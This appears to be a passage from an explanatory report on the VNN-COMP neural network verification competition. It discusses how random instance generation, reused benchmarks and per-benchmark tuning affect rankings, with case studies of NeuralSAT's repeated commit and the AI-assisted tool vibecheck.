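The organisers' main defence against tuning to particular instances is to generate the instances randomly. A proposer writes a script that generates them from a random seed. Teams tune on one set, and the organisers then use a new seed to generate the set for the final run. The organisers encouraged proposers to supply such a script in 2021 and made randomisation mandatory in 2022.

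The practice appears to have continued. Kaulen and colleagues write that in 2025 the participants chose their parameters before the final test sets became public. On VNN-COMP's 2026 website, the organizers ask proposers to include seed-based generation. But the rules in the 2025 and 2026 reports contain no mention of seeds or tuning, and Ladner and colleagues say only that the tool authors provided the parameters.

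Drawing new images for the final run makes it useless to store answers or to pick settings that happen to work on a few particular images. If 2,000 images qualify for a benchmark and the script picks 100, two draws would share five images on average, so nearly all the final images would be new to the tools.

However, a new draw usually leaves the networks unchanged. A team can run thousands of practice properties on a network in advance and learn, for example, which neurons are most useful to split. This knowledge will probably help on new images too. The image size, ε and time limit also stay the same, so settings tuned on the practice set should still work.

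How much a new seed can change depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a new draw could change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | nothing | all networks and properties |
| cersyve | nothing | the networks, and a property that covers the whole state space |
| Collins RUL CNN | the sensor readings around which two of the three kinds of property apply | the networks and the if-then properties |
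| Traffic Signs Recognition | the three images per network | the networks and the five values of ε |
| VGGNet16 | the images and the affected pixels | the network |
| TLL Verify Bench | the limit on the output and its direction | the networks, which a fixed procedure selects |
| SAT ReLU | the formula, and with it the network | the way of building a network from a formula |

For ACAS Xu, the final run is identical to the practice run. The organisers also publish the result files of every contest, so a developer could copy the answers into a tool. The reports contain no evidence that anyone has done so, and a built-in answer list would be easy to spot in public code. A milder but more realistic concern is that a team can keep adjusting its tool until it finishes every instance in time, and so know its result before the contest starts.

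### Old benchmarks and old seeds

Many of the benchmarks that return each year have changed little. Of the 24 regular-track benchmarks in 2026, 15 still had 2022, 2023 or 2024 in their names, and the organisers reprint many of their descriptions from year to year. The reports don't list the seeds the organisers used, so readers can't confirm from them that a benchmark such as VGGNet16 had new pictures each time.

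Some benchmarks are hard to regenerate because their proposers selected the instances so carefully:

- The power-grid researchers behind ml4acopf provide a fixed random seed, with which the benchmark withstands their simple PGD attack. With a different seed, they would have to run the attack again to make the same promise.
- For CIFAR100, the α,β-CROWN team filtered out the easy images in advance on a machine with a graphics processor, because the networks are large. A script can only draw fresh images from a stored list of those that passed.
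- Challenging Certified Training, the 2026 benchmark that Kaulen sorted by difficulty, depends on 60,000 earlier runs of α,β-CROWN. Fresh instances have to come from those runs, or the proposer has to repeat the work on other images.

Choosing difficult instances makes a benchmark better at separating strong tools, but it also makes the same instances more likely to return the next year.

When Brix and colleagues considered accepting tools throughout the year, they noted that teams could tune on the evaluation instances before submitting, which would skew the comparison. Reusing an unchanged benchmark in a yearly contest gives teams the same opportunity, with twelve months to tune their tools.

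### The verifier that claims to need no tuning

NeuralSAT's developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, write in both the 2025 and 2026 reports that their tool works "out of the box" on the competition's benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, so if they are right, a tool could place high without being tuned for each benchmark.

The claim means only that nobody adjusts the parameters between benchmarks. The developers could still have picked defaults that do well on average across the competition's benchmarks, which would be tuning to the whole collection at once. Running NeuralSAT also involves at least one important choice, because Zhou and colleagues ran it both with neuron splitting and with input splitting in their soundness tests. An automatic rule may make that choice, and such a rule would be useful to outsiders.

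The 2026 contest looks like an accidental experiment on NeuralSAT, which has the same commit (a label for one exact version of a program's code) in both reports. CORA, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT all have new commits. If the reported commits are correct, the George Mason team entered identical code twice, and NeuralSAT dropped from second of seven tools to fourth of 13.

But several other things changed between the two contests. Vibecheck was new, and it finished ahead of NeuralSAT. So did PyRAT, which moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with a graphics processor. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, adding seven from the extended track and one new benchmark. The additions included the road-sign networks with sign functions and the power-grid networks with sines and cosines.

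Under the stricter check of counterexamples, NeuralSAT's wrong answers also rose, from at most 17 the year before to 94. If the code was the same, a new bug can't explain the rise, but rounding might. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If a pixel may not exceed 0.1 and a tool reports this number in its counterexample, the input lies just outside the allowed range, and the 2026 check would reject it. The benchmarks new to the regular track could also account for some of the 94.

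NeuralSAT finished 88.1 points behind PyRAT, less than a single benchmark can be worth. Without the penalties, it might have finished third, but the overall results don't show which benchmarks they came from.

The repeated commit could also be a clerical error. The organisers reproduce the teams' own descriptions, and NeuralSAT's is almost identical in both years, so somebody may have forgotten to update the entry. In that case the drop in rank would not show how unchanged code performs.

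### Second place after two months

Vibecheck finished second in both tracks in 2026, its first contest. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software developed by telling an AI system what to write.

Most of its methods are familiar: bound propagation with adjustable slopes, several ways of representing sets of values, and an exact solver. It adds a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors that the developers describe as "maybe new". In the regular track it scored 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. The nnenum tool, which Bak has developed since before the first contest and Wehbe also worked on in 2026, came eleventh with 489.3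 points.

The two developers don't say whether vibecheck uses different settings for different benchmarks. The way they built it would make it easy to fit the tool closely to the competition, because an AI assistant can repeatedly change the code, run it on the public benchmarks and compare its answers with those of earlier tools. The 25 returning benchmarks, with their time limits and published results, are a ready-made test suite.

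Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track were new, so no results from earlier years existed for them. Vibecheck scored 574 of 600 points in that track. Even if all 26 points it lost were on the new benchmarks, it scored 374 of 400 on them, or 93.5%. It did about as well there as in the regular track, which counts against the idea that it only works on familiar problems. The evidence is limited because the new benchmarks were also public before the deadline, and because points are relative to the best tool in a track where only six tools scored.

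Bak also knew the competition unusually well. He was one of its two general chairs in 2026 and had proposed or co-proposed several of its benchmarks. A newcomer with the same assistant might need longer. Still, a team of two scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN's team of nine, so the work needed to support every benchmark may be falling quickly. If more teams can support them all, differences in score will depend less than they have so far on how many kinds of network each tool can read.

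### The argument for allowing it

Brix and colleagues defend tuning because it lets teams show the maximum performance of their tools. Without it, a strong method with badly chosen defaults could lose to a weaker method with good ones, and the ranking would partly measure how well developers guessed the right defaults. Tuning is also realistic for some uses. An aircraft manufacturer that has to prove ten properties of 45 fixed networks would be willing to spend weeks finding the right settings, because it only has to do so once.

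Brix and colleagues accept that choosing the settings is both essential and very difficult for a practitioner with a new network and no detailed knowledge of the tool. Kaulen gives the complexity of configuring modern verifiers as one reason for entering SuperSimple in the competition. For these users, the competition's results are closer to an upper limit on performance than to a forecast of it.

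The size of the gap is hard to measure because the competition ranks one configured version of each tool and doesn't run it again at default settings. Kaulen's preparation for Challenging Certified Training comes closest to such a run, because he left α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration. The tool settled 95% of the properties within the 1,000-second limit, but that includes images that the networks misclassify even without any disturbance, where there is nothing to prove. Among the 36,694 correctly classified images, it settled about 92%. So it can do well without special settings, at least on networks trained to be easy to verify and with a generous time limit.

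The same benchmark could show what tuning adds. The contest probably allowed less time per instance than Kaulen's trial. If α,β-CROWN still solved any of the 18 instances that had timed out in the trial, the gain must have come from better settings, newer code or faster hardware. The results for individual instances are public, so anyone could check.

Brix and colleagues suggest restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, so that developers have a reason to make their tools configure themselves. This may hurt the performance of branch-and-bound tools less than it seems. Each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so a tool that divides its time equally between two strategies loses roughly one level of splitting on the better one, whereas a tool that commits to the wrong strategy may never finish.

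They also propose generating random networks as well as random properties, which would prevent teams from studying a network in advance. That is easy for synthetic benchmarks such as SAT ReLU and TLL Verify Bench, whose networks already come from random generators. For image classifiers, benchmark proposers would have to train new networks for every contest after teams had submitted their tools, and check that the networks are neither trivial nor impossible to verify. This is far more work than sampling new images. In 2026, three years after the review, Ladner and colleagues still listed "the reduction of tool tuning" among the ideas for future competitions.
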